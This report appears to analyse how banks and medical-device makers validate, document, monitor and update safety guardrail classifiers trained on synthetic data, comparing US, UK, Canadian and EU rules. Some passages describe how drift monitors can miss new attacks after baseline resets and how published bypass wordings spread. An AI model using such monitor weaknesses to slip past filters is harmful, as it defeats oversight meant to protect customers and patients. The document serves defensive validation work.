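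A guardrail's accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar data. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of the prompts that did not come from public datasets. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) similarly found that AI moderators did well on synthetic benchmarks but poorly on real posts with implicit abuse. But a small Chinese filter described in *Libra* (2025) did better on real items (79.7% right) than on synthetic ones (74.2%). A bank therefore can't estimate how its filter will do on real replies by subtracting a standard amount from its synthetic score.

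## What the documentation must show

To learn why a filter does well on one test set and badly on another, a validator has to find out how the developer made the training examples. For a guardrail trained on synthetic data, only the developer's records can provide that information. Supervisors differ greatly in how much they want those records to contain.

### How much each regime wants in writing

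SR 26-2 has the least detail. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies give documentation one short paragraph, on continuity of operations and the tracking of recommendations, responses and exceptions. Elsewhere they expect validators to assess and document a model's design, including its assumptions, qualitative judgements and choice of data. The bank would therefore record why it trained its investment-advice filter on generated replies, but the text doesn't specify whether it should also record the prompts. The 2011 guidance set a clearer standard, that "parties unfamiliar with a model" should be able to understand its workings, limitations and key assumptions from the documentation.

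British supervisors go further, at least for models that estimate a bank's losses in a crisis. According to Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an independent third party should be able to understand such a model's documentation and, in principle, replicate the results. SS1/23 itself, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), treats results that are hard to reproduce as a source of higher model risk. The FDA's draft guidance has a similar test, which is that a competent AI practitioner should be able to produce "an equivalent model" from the maker's description.

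The FDA's draft is also the most detailed about data. The maker should give the size of each data set, the instructions to labellers, the method for checking labellers' consistency and a plan for correcting wrong labels. It should also track data set versions and specify the data used to train any pre-trained model. A maker that starts from Google's Gemma can't specify that data properly, because Google describes it only in general terms. A model card (a short, standardised summary of a model) is optional under the draft. The FDA's example card is for users and healthcare providers, so it would not replace the longer file that reviewers read.

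From August 2028, EU law will require a technical file for the symptom assistant. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file must cover, where relevant, where the training data came from and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. It must also describe any use of "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties", which arguably includes a generator. The people responsible must sign and date the test reports. Article 18 of the Act requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the product goes on sale, which is longer than most hosted language models stay available.

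Among bank supervisors, Canada's OSFI is the most explicit about synthetic data. Under its *Guideline E-23* (2025), a bank should document the provenance and use of synthetic data, which experts influenced the model, and how their judgement affects its output. For a synthetic-data guardrail, those experts include whoever wrote the generator's instructions.

OSFI also lists 17 facts that a bank's inventory should record for each model with more than negligible risk, including its version, approved uses, limitations, data sources and dependencies. US supervisors let the bank decide what its inventory contains. The generator should be listed as a dependency even though the filter doesn't use it once running. If compliance staff discover that the generator misreads the rule on comparing funds, they can search that field to find the tax-advice filter that was also trained on its text.

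The Canadian rules also cover a language model acting as a judge, because OSFI's definition of a model includes AI methods in general. In the US, such a judge falls under the OCC's framework for examiners. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what such a system is and is not designed to do, which data it may access and when a person must review its work. The judge's prompt needs the same version control as a classifier's training data.

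### A record for a synthetic training set

None of these texts lists the facts that a bank should record about generated training examples. Put together, they suggest something like this for the investment-advice filter:

| Item | What the bank records | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Full text, version and date | Find examples labelled under an older rule |
| Generator | Provider, exact version, dates of use and terms of use | Choose a test generator from another family |
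| Prompts and settings | Every instruction, and the settings that control how much the answers vary | See which forms of advice anyone asked for |
| Seeds | The sample messages and their source | Check that the test set has a different source |
| Filters | Each rule or AI judge, with its rejection rate for each form of violation | See which forms the filters removed |
| Labelling rules | Who or what labelled the examples, with the instructions and the method for settling disagreements | Compare the labels with the policy |
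| Human checks | Number of examples, readers' expertise, agreement rate and corrections | Estimate the share of wrong labels |
| Known gaps | Forms, languages and groups of users with few or no examples | Plan tests and limits on use |

The documentation needs to break down rejection rates by form of violation, because an overall rate can hide the loss of most examples of one form. Suppose the generator writes 9,000 direct recommendations and 1,000 anecdotes about customers who did well from a fund. The AI judges reject 10% of the recommendations but 70% of the anecdotes, which they label ambiguous. The overall rejection rate is only 16%, but the training set is left with 8,100 recommendations and 300 anecdotes, so the share of anecdotes falls from 10% to 3.6%.

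Overall agreement between readers is as misleading here as for real replies. If two readers each marked 5% of the examples as violations at random, they would agree on 90.5% of all examples. The record should give the share of violations in the sample and report agreement on borderline examples separately.

The bank should attach most of these facts to each example and not just to the data set. Each generated reply would then have a policy version, a prompt number, a generator version, the intended label and the judges' verdicts. If the bank later allows its chatbot to name the default fund in a workplace pension, it can pick out the examples about pensions and relabel those alone. (Retraining on them is a change to the filter, with its own controls.)

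The amount of detail can depend on the risk. In its response to comments, published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI wrote that it expects the rigour of data lineage to match a model's risk rating. The prompts, the generator's version and a saved copy of the data would probably be enough for the filter that stops the chatbot from writing Python code.

### What is hard to record

A hosted generator runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can change or withdraw it. Some names, such as "GPT-4o", have referred to several dated versions, so the bank should record the dated version. Once the provider withdraws that version, nobody can generate more examples with it or test whether it would ever have written an anecdote. The bank can avoid this by using an open model and saving its weights (the model's learned parameters), as a developer could with the 74 open generators behind *SingGuard-NSFA*.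 Otherwise, the validator should test the generator while it is still available.

The same model may give different outputs for the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to an open Qwen model 1,000 times, with random variation switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed mainly because the server's calculations changed slightly with the number of requests it was handling at once. After the team rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a bank that uses a hosted generator has no control over that software.

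This matters much less if the bank keeps the examples themselves. Two million pairs of prompts, as many as Chua and colleagues generated, would take about 4 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes each. A validator can retrain the filter from the saved text and check that it performs about the same, which should satisfy the FDA's test of an equivalent model. The rejected examples are also worth keeping because they are the only way to check whether the filters threw out good ones.

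Vendors often treat their prompts as trade secrets. According to Deloitte's *From principle to practice*, British supervisors accept that a vendor's documentation will leave out proprietary information, but expect the bank to get enough to validate its use of the model. OSFI declined to make any allowance for vendors unwilling to share documentation. It also wants reviews of a vendor's model to cover the model's inputs, including other models that feed it. The generator determined what the filter learned, so a vendor would have only a weak argument for leaving it out of the review on the grounds that it doesn't feed the finished filter.

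Vendors have good reason to keep some of the record from the public, since attackers could use a list of known gaps to choose what to try. Vendors can publish a short card and show the full record to customers' validators under a confidentiality agreement.

The documentation should include the generator's terms of use because they may restrict training on its output. OpenAI's business terms have barred customers from using output to develop competing models, with an exception for classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute or sell. A bank could rely on that exception for its own filter, but a vendor that sells filters could not. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows training on the model's output, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Providers revise such terms, so the bank should save the version in force when it generated the data.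 A vendor that has broken the terms might have to withdraw its filter at short notice.

### What published model cards disclose

The model cards for four widely used guardrails from 2025 contain little of this information. All four were trained partly on machine-written text, though none was trained only on synthetic data.

| | Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Granite Guardian 3.2 (IBM) | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | NemoGuard content safety (NVIDIA) |
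|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the training set | No | No | 1.19 million examples | About 33,000, including test items, in a public data set |
| Models that wrote the text | No | Partly | No | Yes, for most replies |
| Source of the labels | Partly | Yes, for the human labels | No | Yes, for each example |
| Generation prompts and settings | No | No | No | No |
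| Rejection rates | No | No | No | No |

Meta says it trained Llama Guard 4 on a blend of the data used for two earlier versions and additional multilingual and multi-image examples. It gives the ratio of text to image data, about three to one, but no totals. In the model card, Meta warns that the filter may be vulnerable to prompt injection and that some categories, such as defamation, require up-to-date facts. These are limitations of the finished filter, so a validator would still not know which kinds of message were scarce in training.

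In its model card, IBM explains that people labelled replies from its Granite models and from Mixtral, an open model by the French company Mistral, and gives the labellers' ages, education and ethnicity. IBM gives much less detail about the synthetic examples it added to cover jailbreaks and invented facts, and about the models that wrote them. Alibaba leaves the origin of its data to a separate technical report.

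NVIDIA comes closest to providing the record described above because it published its data. Each row shows whether a label came from a person or from a panel of language models, so a bank could relabel a few hundred rows of each kind and compare the error rates. The bank could also search the data for examples resembling investment advice, but it would probably find few because the categories cover general harms.

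Research papers tend to disclose more than cards, and often name the generator and the source of any seeds. But *BARRED* omits the share of wrong labels, and Anthropic's paper omits the size of its training set. A bank that wanted to use any of these filters would have to ask the developer for the missing information or rely on its own tests.

### Whether synthetic data are easier to document

Developers can argue that synthetic data are better documented than real data, because every example has a known origin. If a bank's compliance staff find 20 mislabelled examples that all came from the same prompt, they can check every other example from that prompt. Customers' messages have no prompt to trace an error back to, although a record of who labelled each one would help. The *BARRED* debate provides an even fuller record, since a reviewer could read each rejected draft, the judges' objections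 and the rewritten version.

For privacy reasons, a bank may have to delete old chat logs or remove personal details from them, and it can't freely show them to an outside reviewer. It can usually keep synthetic examples indefinitely and give the reviewer the whole set.

But the log exists only if the developer saved it at the time, and the published cards suggest that many developers either don't save one or don't share it. The log also doesn't cover the generator's own training data. These data are usually secret and may include public benchmarks, so a "new" example could be a near-copy of a test item. The log would correctly list the generator as the source but wouldn't show the copying, so the bank would have to search for close matches between the training and test sets.

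A chat log with a date and a product name is evidence that a customer wrote a message like that, while the log of a synthetic example shows only that someone asked a model for it. Good records still make synthetic data easier to audit for wrong labels and missing topics, so the bank should expect more complete records from a vendor that uses such data.

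## Monitoring after release and control of changes

Even complete records of a synthetic training set don't show what customers or patients will write. If a developer used no real messages before release, live traffic is the first evidence about real use. Monitoring then has to serve partly as validation, because the filter may never have performed well on real messages.

A monitor that looks only for drift compares today's traffic with earlier traffic, so it will not find a failure that has been there since release. If the bank's investment-advice filter has missed anecdotes since its first day, those misses are part of the baseline and the monitor reports no change. Compliance staff therefore need to read a sample of the first weeks' replies before the bank treats those weeks as normal.

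A filter that starts well can also get worse. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier of Stack Exchange questions that was not retrained for 52 weeks. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Retraining every quarter kept performance much more stable. Ways of recommending a fund probably change more slowly than the topics on a forum, so the bank's filter might decline more slowly.

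### What each regime asks for

Under SR 26-2, monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies let the bank decide how often to monitor, depending on the model's nature and materiality and on the availability of new data. If performance declines, the bank may adjust the model, redevelop it or add an "overlay", a correction applied to its output. For the advice filter, an overlay could be a temporary rule that blocks any reply containing "a customer in your position".

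The OCC's framework for examiners is more useful on rare failures. According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". The second category fits a guardrail's misses well. A filter that lets through 5 improper replies out of 100,000 performs very well on average, but one of those five might persuade a customer to move her pension.

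The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers monitor devices for changes in performance, inputs and conditions of use, and plan how they will respond. The methods are still unsettled. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, and Congress has told it to report whether it needs new powers to oversee them after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

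The EU AI Act imposes the firmest duties, though they will not apply to the symptom assistant until August 2028. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan that forms part of the technical file. Article 73 generally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, most such reports are made under the existing device rules instead. None of the four regimes sets a miss rate at which a company must act.

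### Signals that need no new labels

The simplest signal is the flag rate. The bank's filter, with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%, flags 1,094 replies a day. If the false alarm rate rises to 1.5%, about 500 more flags appear and the bank will notice within a day. But if the miss rate rises from 5% to 50%, flags fall only from 1,094 to 1,049, and chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about 33. If the chatbot starts giving a new kind of advice that the filter never catches, the flag rate doesn't change.

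The bank can also compare the distribution of scores from week to week. This picks up changes that leave the number of flags the same, such as a growing group of replies just below the threshold. This comparison works better on a narrower set of messages. If 2,000 of the 100,000 daily replies mention funds, shares or pensions, 20 unusual replies are 1% of that group but only 0.02% of all traffic. *DriftGuard* (2026), which tested monitors for toxic content, similarly found that those aimed at harmful content detected targeted shifts that a measure of overall drift missed.

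The software a filter depends on can change while the traffic stays the same. Many classifiers read embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model produces from the text. If a vendor updates that model, the classifier receives different numbers for the same sentence. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines this problem and counts a wrong decision made with more than 80% confidence as a "silent failure". A monitor that flags only uncertain scores would miss these failures. The bank can catch many of them by running the same few hundred labelled messages through the filter every day and checking whether any decisions change.

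### Signals that need people

Only a reader who knows the policy can confirm that the filter missed a violation, so the bank has to keep auditing unflagged replies for as long as it uses the filter.

Customers can report false alarms if the chatbot offers a button labelled "this was a fair question". Such appeals provide little information about misses. Incident reports reveal misses, but usually late and only after harm. Staff should search the logs for similar replies after each incident report.

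The triggers in this table are examples for the bank, not figures from any regulator.

| Signal | What it can reveal | New labels needed? | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | More false alarms, or a large attack that the filter catches | No | 20% above or below normal for that weekday |
| Score distribution, overall and for replies about investments | New kinds of reply | No | A bigger shift than in any week of the audited baseline |
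| Fixed test messages, run daily | A change in the filter or its software | No | Any changed decision without a planned update |
| Audit of flagged replies | False alarms | Yes | Fewer than 5% of flags correct |
| Audit of unflagged replies | Misses, including unfamiliar forms | Yes | One violation of a form absent from the training data |
| Appeals | False alarms that annoyed a customer | Yes, to decide each appeal | Twice the usual weekly number |
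| Incident reports | Misses that caused harm | Yes, to confirm the cause | Any confirmed case |

Tight triggers produce more false alerts. If each of these seven signals had an independent 1% chance of a false alert on any day, the bank would have at least one to investigate on about 25 days a year. That is tolerable for a filter this important, but the bank should name the person who must respond, set a deadline and give that person authority to restrict the chatbot. Otherwise, staff may get used to ignoring alerts.

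### A test of drift detection

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a drift monitor that needs no labels while it runs. They trained a small add-on model (a probe) to estimate, from a classifier's internal activity, the chance that each decision conflicts with the operator's policy. The monitor sends an alert when doubtful decisions stay more common than in normal traffic. It tracks allowed and blocked messages separately because errors are misses in the first group and false alarms in the second.

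The classifier was Llama Guard 3, and the traffic came from a public dataset. After 2,000 ordinary items, the team gradually mixed in a category of harm that the probe had never seen, raising its share from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic and about 420 of its items had arrived. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on traffic with no drift.

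An ordinary comparison of score distributions also detected all 100 cases. It was a little slower, with a typical share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. A bank that can see only a vendor's scores may therefore detect large shifts almost as well as one with more access.

Both methods would probably miss the bank's most likely problem. If anecdotes make up a tenth of its violations, they are 0.01% of its replies. Even if they became ten times as common, they would be only 0.1% of replies, less than a hundredth of the 11.5% share in the experiment. The experiment also used simulated drift, in one category at a time, and live traffic is messier.

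Repairing the probe was harder than detecting the drift. After an alarm, the team had GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, label new items and then retrained the probe. In 79 of 100 cases, this brought performance to within five percentage points of its level before the drift, using a median of 600 labels. However, retraining raised the share of violations caught in only 44 of those 79 cases. A bank that used compliance staff to label the items would pay much more.

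Sandoval and Topcu also ran five series of consecutive attacks. After each repair, they added the latest attack to the traffic that the monitor treated as normal. Two of the series ended when a new attack set off no alarm. A bank that resets its baseline after every update could cause its monitor to miss new attacks in the same way, so it should also keep comparing new traffic with traffic from the original audited weeks.

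### The predetermined change control plan

A trained classifier needs new data and retraining whenever its policy changes, as *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes. With synthetic data, this can take an afternoon, but medical device rules are designed for slower change. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission.

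In 2022 Congress created an exception. A maker can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in one. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three components:

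- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, how often the maker expects to make them, and whether software or a person will put them into effect.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing an update.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together, including their effects on the rest of the device.

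An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is only advice. The FDA says that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can seize such devices. If a maker skipped a promised check by clinicians so that it could release a repair sooner, it could break the law even if the repair worked.

### One update under such a plan

Suppose monitoring shows that the symptom assistant's filter misses heart attacks that patients describe as indigestion. The authorised plan lets the maker retrain the same classifier on more generated descriptions of emergencies already on its list. Two confirmed misses of the same form trigger retraining.

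The team generates 2,000 messages describing heart attacks that feel like indigestion, and clinicians check a sample of the labels. Separate staff collect real messages for the test and keep them from the people who write the generator's instructions. The protocol sets three pass marks in advance. The filter must miss at most half as many of these heart attacks as before, its overall miss rate may rise by at most one percentage point, and its false alarm rate must stay below 2.5%.

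The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original and the most recent one. If each version were compared only with the one before it, six updates that each raised the overall miss rate by one percentage point could take the rate from 10% to 16% without failing a test.

The retrained filter catches many more of the heart attacks, but its false alarm rate rises from 2% to 3.5% because it now flags ordinary indigestion. At 9,900 harmless messages a day, it would wrongly send about 347 people to urgent care instead of 198. The maker has to record the failure and keep the old version in service. The maker then adds generated examples of ordinary indigestion and retrains the filter, which brings the false alarm rate down to 2.2%. If the plan allows a further attempt, the maker should test it on fresh messages.

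Synthetic data speed up retraining but not testing, which needs real examples. If two of the 100 emergencies a day are heart attacks described as indigestion, collecting 100 real examples takes 50 days, and someone has to find them among 500,000 messages. The maker can save time by collecting and labelling real emergencies continuously from the day of release, or by asking hospitals for examples. In the meantime, the maker might tell everyone who mentions indigestion which symptoms need urgent help, but the plan would also have to include this change if it could significantly affect safety.

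A plan cannot cover every change, because it must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA gives examples of changes that would need a new submission, such as offering patients a skin-lesion tool that the agency authorised for doctors. A version of the symptom assistant for children would probably need a new submission too.

### When a change makes a new model

SR 26-2 does not define a new model. The agencies only list the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that affect when and how often a bank validates. The withdrawn 2011 guidance was clearer because it called for validation of material changes. A practical test is to ask which of the old results still apply after a change. The bank column in this table follows that test, and the FDA column is a likely reading of guidance that does not mention generators.

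| Change | What the old results no longer show | Bank's advice filter | Symptom assistant under FDA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples from the same generator | How the retrained filter decides | Rerun the tests on real replies | No new submission if the plan covers it |
| New generator | Also whether the training labels follow the policy | Rerun the tests and check a sample of labels | No new submission if the plan allows it and sets a check |
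| New policy | Which answers are right | Relabel the test set and validate again | New submission likely if the intended use changes |
| New chatbot, same filter | How the filter and chatbot work together | Collect new replies and validate again | Test the whole assistant; new submission likely unless the plan covers it |
| Same filter in another product | Which messages it meets and how much a miss matters | Analyse the new use and its controls | New submission likely |

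Companies may overlook the effect of a new chatbot because the filter itself hasn't changed. The bank's filter reads the chatbot's replies, so a new chatbot changes all of its input. If the old chatbot gave advice bluntly and the new one gives it through anecdotes, the filter's miss rate could rise sharply as soon as the new one is introduced. The bank's contract should therefore require the chatbot's provider to announce updates in advance. The symptom assistant's filter reads patients' messages, which would change less, but the new chatbot might give bad advice in the cases that the filter misses.

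According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess a language-model judge's risk after a material change under the OCC's framework. A new prompt probably counts as a material change, so the bank should then rerun its tests.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The maker of the symptom assistant therefore has a reason to describe routine retraining in its original file, much as it would in an FDA plan. Switching to a new generator could still count as a substantial modification if the maker committed in that file to particular checks on the training data and the new data had not passed them.

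### Fast repair and unreviewed change

The case for fast changes is strongest during an attack. Once someone publishes a wording that gets past the filter, thousands of people can copy it, and more of them get through each day while the fix is under review. Slow review also gives companies a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

A quick repair can easily make something else worse. In the one case where Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier itself, they repeated the training five times from different random starting points. The share of violations caught rose by about six percentage points on average, but four of the five versions blocked too many harmless messages. A team that checked only whether the repair stopped the attack would have missed this problem. Refitting the probe afterwards brought all five versions back within the limits.

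The bank can review an update quickly by running the old and new versions side by side and reading only the replies on which they disagree. Suppose it has retrained the filter to catch anecdotes, and the versions disagree on 300 of a day's 100,000 replies. One person can read those in five hours. The new version flags 260 replies that the old one allowed, of which 8 are violations and 252 are harmless. It allows 40 that the old one flagged, of which 1 is a violation and 39 are harmless. The update therefore catches 7 more violations a day and adds 213 false alarms. Nobody has to read the other 99,700 replies, because both versions treat them the same way. The comparison measures only the effect of the update, so it doesn't reveal violations that both versions miss.

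For most guardrails, the best compromise is to agree in advance which changes can go out before a full review. The bank could let its team release a narrow block within an hour if the block expires after a week without a validator's approval. Changes that let more messages through would wait for the side-by-side comparison. This works less well for the symptom assistant, because a stricter filter can send hundreds of people to hospital unnecessarily.

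Fully automatic retraining is harder to justify. The FDA will consider plans for it and suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software may change. The law firm King & Spalding objects in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) that validating the entire device after every change is a "significant barrier" to systems that learn continuously. That barrier is useful for a guardrail trained on synthetic data. If a generator produces training data that misstates a new policy and the software automatically retrains the guardrail on it, the guardrail will enforce the mistake on every message until a person notices.

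## A trial validation of one synthetic-data guardrail

*BARRED*, the debate method described earlier, is a good candidate for a trial validation. Its filters meet the strict definition of a synthetic-data guardrail, and Mazza and Levi published their code and test sets, which gives a validator more evidence than most products provide. The trial is only a reasoned exercise. No regulator has judged *BARRED*, and Mazza and Levi wrote the paper as research, not for a regulator.

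Suppose the bank and the maker of the symptom assistant each follow the published method and have no evidence beyond the paper. Each company writes a policy and supplies a few unlabelled samples, GPT-5-mini generates and debates 1,000 examples, and the company trains GPT-4.1-nano on them. A bank validator could reasonably allow limited use of the investment-advice filter with extra controls, but not full use. The emergency filter would not be ready for any patient to depend on, because none of the published tests involved emergencies.

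The marks below assume that SR 26-2 covers the bank's filter and that the FDA reviews the emergency filter as part of the assistant.

| | Bank's advice filter | Evidence that would close the gap | Emergency filter | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Met | None, if the bank's policy is clear | Partly met | A statement of who the patients are, which emergencies count and what follows a flag |
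| Independence of reviewers | Missing | Review by experts outside the development team who can delay the launch | Missing | Masked labelling by clinicians with no tie to the maker |
| Origin of test data | Partly met | Replies from the bank's own chatbot that the developers never saw | Missing | Sequestered patient messages from several health systems |
| Fitness of training data | Partly met | Compliance staff's labels for a sample of the examples, and their own list of forms of advice | Missing | The same from clinicians, with patients' own ways of describing each emergency |
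| Real-world performance | Missing | Misses and false alarms on live replies, with about 300 real violations | Missing | The same for about 300 real emergencies, with the filter and assistant tested together |
| Documentation | Partly met | Share of wrong labels, rejection rates by form of advice, dated model versions | Partly met | The same, plus the labellers' expertise and the risk analysis |
| Monitoring and change control | Missing | An audited baseline, triggers and a named person who must respond | Missing | A monitoring plan and, for planned retraining, an authorised change control plan |

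### Reasons for the marks

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write in SR 26-2 that effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. *BARRED* requires a policy as its main input, and that policy serves as the statement of purpose, so a bank with a careful policy meets this item.

The published health-advice filter is less of a head start for the symptom assistant than it may seem, because it does a different job from the emergency filter. It checks a text for advice, such as "drink plenty of water", whereas the emergency filter checks what a patient types for danger signs, such as "my jaw aches and I feel sick", which may be a heart attack. The health-advice filter is much closer to the bank's, which also has to tell advice from information.

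Its accuracy of 89% on 200 human-curated items, which means 22 errors, is therefore the best available indication of how the bank's filter would do. Mazza and Levi report only accuracy in their main results, so a validator can't tell how many of the errors were misses. If half of the items contained advice, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 22%. At the bank, a 22% miss rate would let through 22 improper replies a day, while a 22% false alarm rate would block about 22,000 harmless ones.

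A validator could quickly get a more precise estimate of the miss rate. The dataset behind the test has 5,656 labelled items, and Mazza and Levi used 220 of them, 20 as seeds and 200 for testing. The other 5,436 include more than 3,000 examples of advice, enough to measure the miss rate to within about one percentage point. The result would apply only to health advice, but a high miss rate there would be a warning for investment advice too.

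Both authors work at Plurai, the company behind the method, and they chose the training data and the tests. This is normal for research, but it doesn't count as effective challenge. This gap is one of the easiest to close because the code is public, so an outsider can repeat the work.

The synthetic test items came from a separate run with new seeds and new dimensions. This is better than setting aside part of the training set, although the same model wrote both the training and test items. The human-curated items are further from the training data, so the bank's filter is rated "partly met" for the origin of test data. The emergency filter gets no credit on this criterion because no test used messages from patients.

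Mazza and Levi report that, for the plan-checking task, the program ran 1,350 debates to produce about 1,000 accepted examples, so roughly a quarter of the debates ended in rejection. In over 30% of the debates, the judges did not all agree with the intended label from the start. The debates clearly changed what went into the training set, but a person would have to relabel some of the accepted examples to find out how many wrong labels remain.

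A validator might also worry that the generator writes every example close to the border between allowed and forbidden. Most replies the bank's filter checks would be about lost cards and opening hours, far from that border. The filter will probably classify these correctly, but the validator would want a test on ordinary replies to confirm it.

The documentation, which includes the prompts, the code, the generator's name and the reasoning setting, is better than that of most commercial filters. For change control, the choice of model matters more. Mazza and Levi trained GPT-4.1-nano through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so a bank that did the same would depend on a host that can withdraw the model. The open Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters scored only one to four points lower on the human-curated tests, and the bank could keep its own copy. A bank might well accept slightly lower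 accuracy for a filter that nobody else can change.

### A staged route from no real data

A builder that starts with no real data can collect the missing evidence in five stages. The first three do not expose customers or patients to the filter's mistakes.

The first stage tests the guardrail on text by independent authors. At the bank, compliance staff who have not seen the generated examples could write 300 improper replies and 300 permitted replies that are close to improper. Other employees could play customers, so that some of the test replies come from the bank's own chatbot. The maker of the symptom assistant could hire trained actors to play patients. According to Innolitics, the FDA's August discussion paper lists this among five ways to confirm that a device works clinically. An actor who receives a description of a heart attack without chest pain and types in her own words provides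 a better test than a doctor who writes a textbook message.

These tests can show that a filter is bad but not how often it will fail in use, because the authors decide how common each form of violation is in the tests.

Shadow running comes next. It needs live traffic, which a new chatbot doesn't have, but the bank can run both the chatbot and the filter in shadow behind its human chat service. The chatbot drafts a reply to each customer's question and the filter judges the draft, but the customer receives only the employee's answer. If customers ask 5,000 questions a day and 1 in 1,000 drafts breaks the policy, the bank collects about 300 violations in 60 days.

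Because the customer responds to the employee and not to the chatbot, the bank learns little from this arrangement about advice that emerges gradually over ten messages. It would have to look for that in a later stage.

The maker of the symptom assistant could do something similar on a hospital's nurse advice line. The FDA's paper calls this "shadow deployment", according to Arnold & Porter. A line that gets 2,000 messages a day, 1% of them emergencies, would receive 300 emergencies in 15 days. A nurse already decides about every message, without seeing the filter's output, so most of the labels require no extra work. Nurses overlook emergencies too, so other clinicians should recheck the messages that the nurse and the filter classify differently, along with a sample of the rest.

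The bank's 300,000 drafts are unlabelled, and one person reading them at a minute each would need 625 working days. In the third stage, experts therefore label a risk-weighted sample. Suppose the filter misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless drafts, flagging 3,282 drafts in total. Compliance staff read all of those, another 5,000 that a judge model from a different family ranks as most suspicious, and 3,000 drawn at random from the rest. This takes about 24 working days of staff time.

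If the judge model's 5,000 include 12 of the 15 misses, the bank measures a miss rate of 4%. The random sample will most likely contain none of the other 3, but finding no misses in a sample of that size is also consistent with about 290 further misses. The 4% figure is therefore plausible but unproven, so people should still check replies in the next stage.

The fourth stage is a limited release with human review. The bank could let its chatbot send 5,000 replies a day, 5% of the planned total. If 2% of those mention funds, shares or pensions, an employee can read all 100 in less than two hours, before they are sent. She should record her own decision on each reply before she sees the filter's. Improper replies without those words would still reach customers, so staff should also read a random sample of the other 4,900.

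For the symptom assistant, a person has to review the messages that the filter does *not* flag, because nurses who reviewed only the flagged ones would catch false alarms but none of the emergencies the filter missed. At 500 messages a day, one full-time nurse could read each message before the assistant's advice goes out. With 5 emergencies a day, the maker would see another 300 emergencies in 60 days, this time in conversations with the assistant itself.

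The last stage is full use, which the bank can reach in steps, for example from 5% of replies to 25% and then to all of them. It should set the pass mark for each step in advance. Before full use, it should also pay people to try to get past the filter, because a small group of early customers may include nobody who wants to. Once the filter covers all replies, human reading can fall to the level of the regular audits.

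### Use before validation is complete

The fourth stage lets customers rely on a filter that the bank has not finished validating. SR 26-2 accepts this in some cases, such as urgent ones, if the bank discloses the limitations and adds controls. The 5% limit and the employee who reads 100 replies a day are such controls. The bank doesn't need anyone's permission, which makes the exception easy to abuse. A marketing date is a weak reason for urgency, and a temporary release can become permanent. The validator should therefore set a date when the release ends unless the bank has the missing evidence by then.

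Device rules allow similar flexibility, but mostly within a study. US law lets a maker supply an unauthorised device for a clinical study under an investigational device exemption. An ethics board must approve the study, patients must generally give informed consent, and the maker may not market the device in the meantime. If the device could seriously harm patients, as an emergency filter could, the FDA must also approve the study. EU law also allows clinical investigations of devices that are not yet on the market. The release in which a nurse reads every message would probably have to be run as a clinical study, unless the FDA admitted the assistant to its TEMPO pilot.

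Shadow running should be easier to arrange because nobody acts on the filter's output. The maker would still need a lawful basis for reading patients' messages, and a hospital's ethics board might want to review the plan.

A full clinical trial may not be necessary. In the discussion paper, the FDA raises the possibility that some generative AI devices could do without a prospective study, which follows new patients from the start. The five approaches that Innolitics lists become steadily more rigorous:

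1. tests on past messages from real patients
2. shadow deployment
3. conversations with actors
4. clinicians' judgements of real cases
5. a prospective study

The staged route would produce most of this evidence before the assistant went on sale. But in the paper, the FDA set no expectations for evidence, so a maker cannot assume that any one of the five would be enough.

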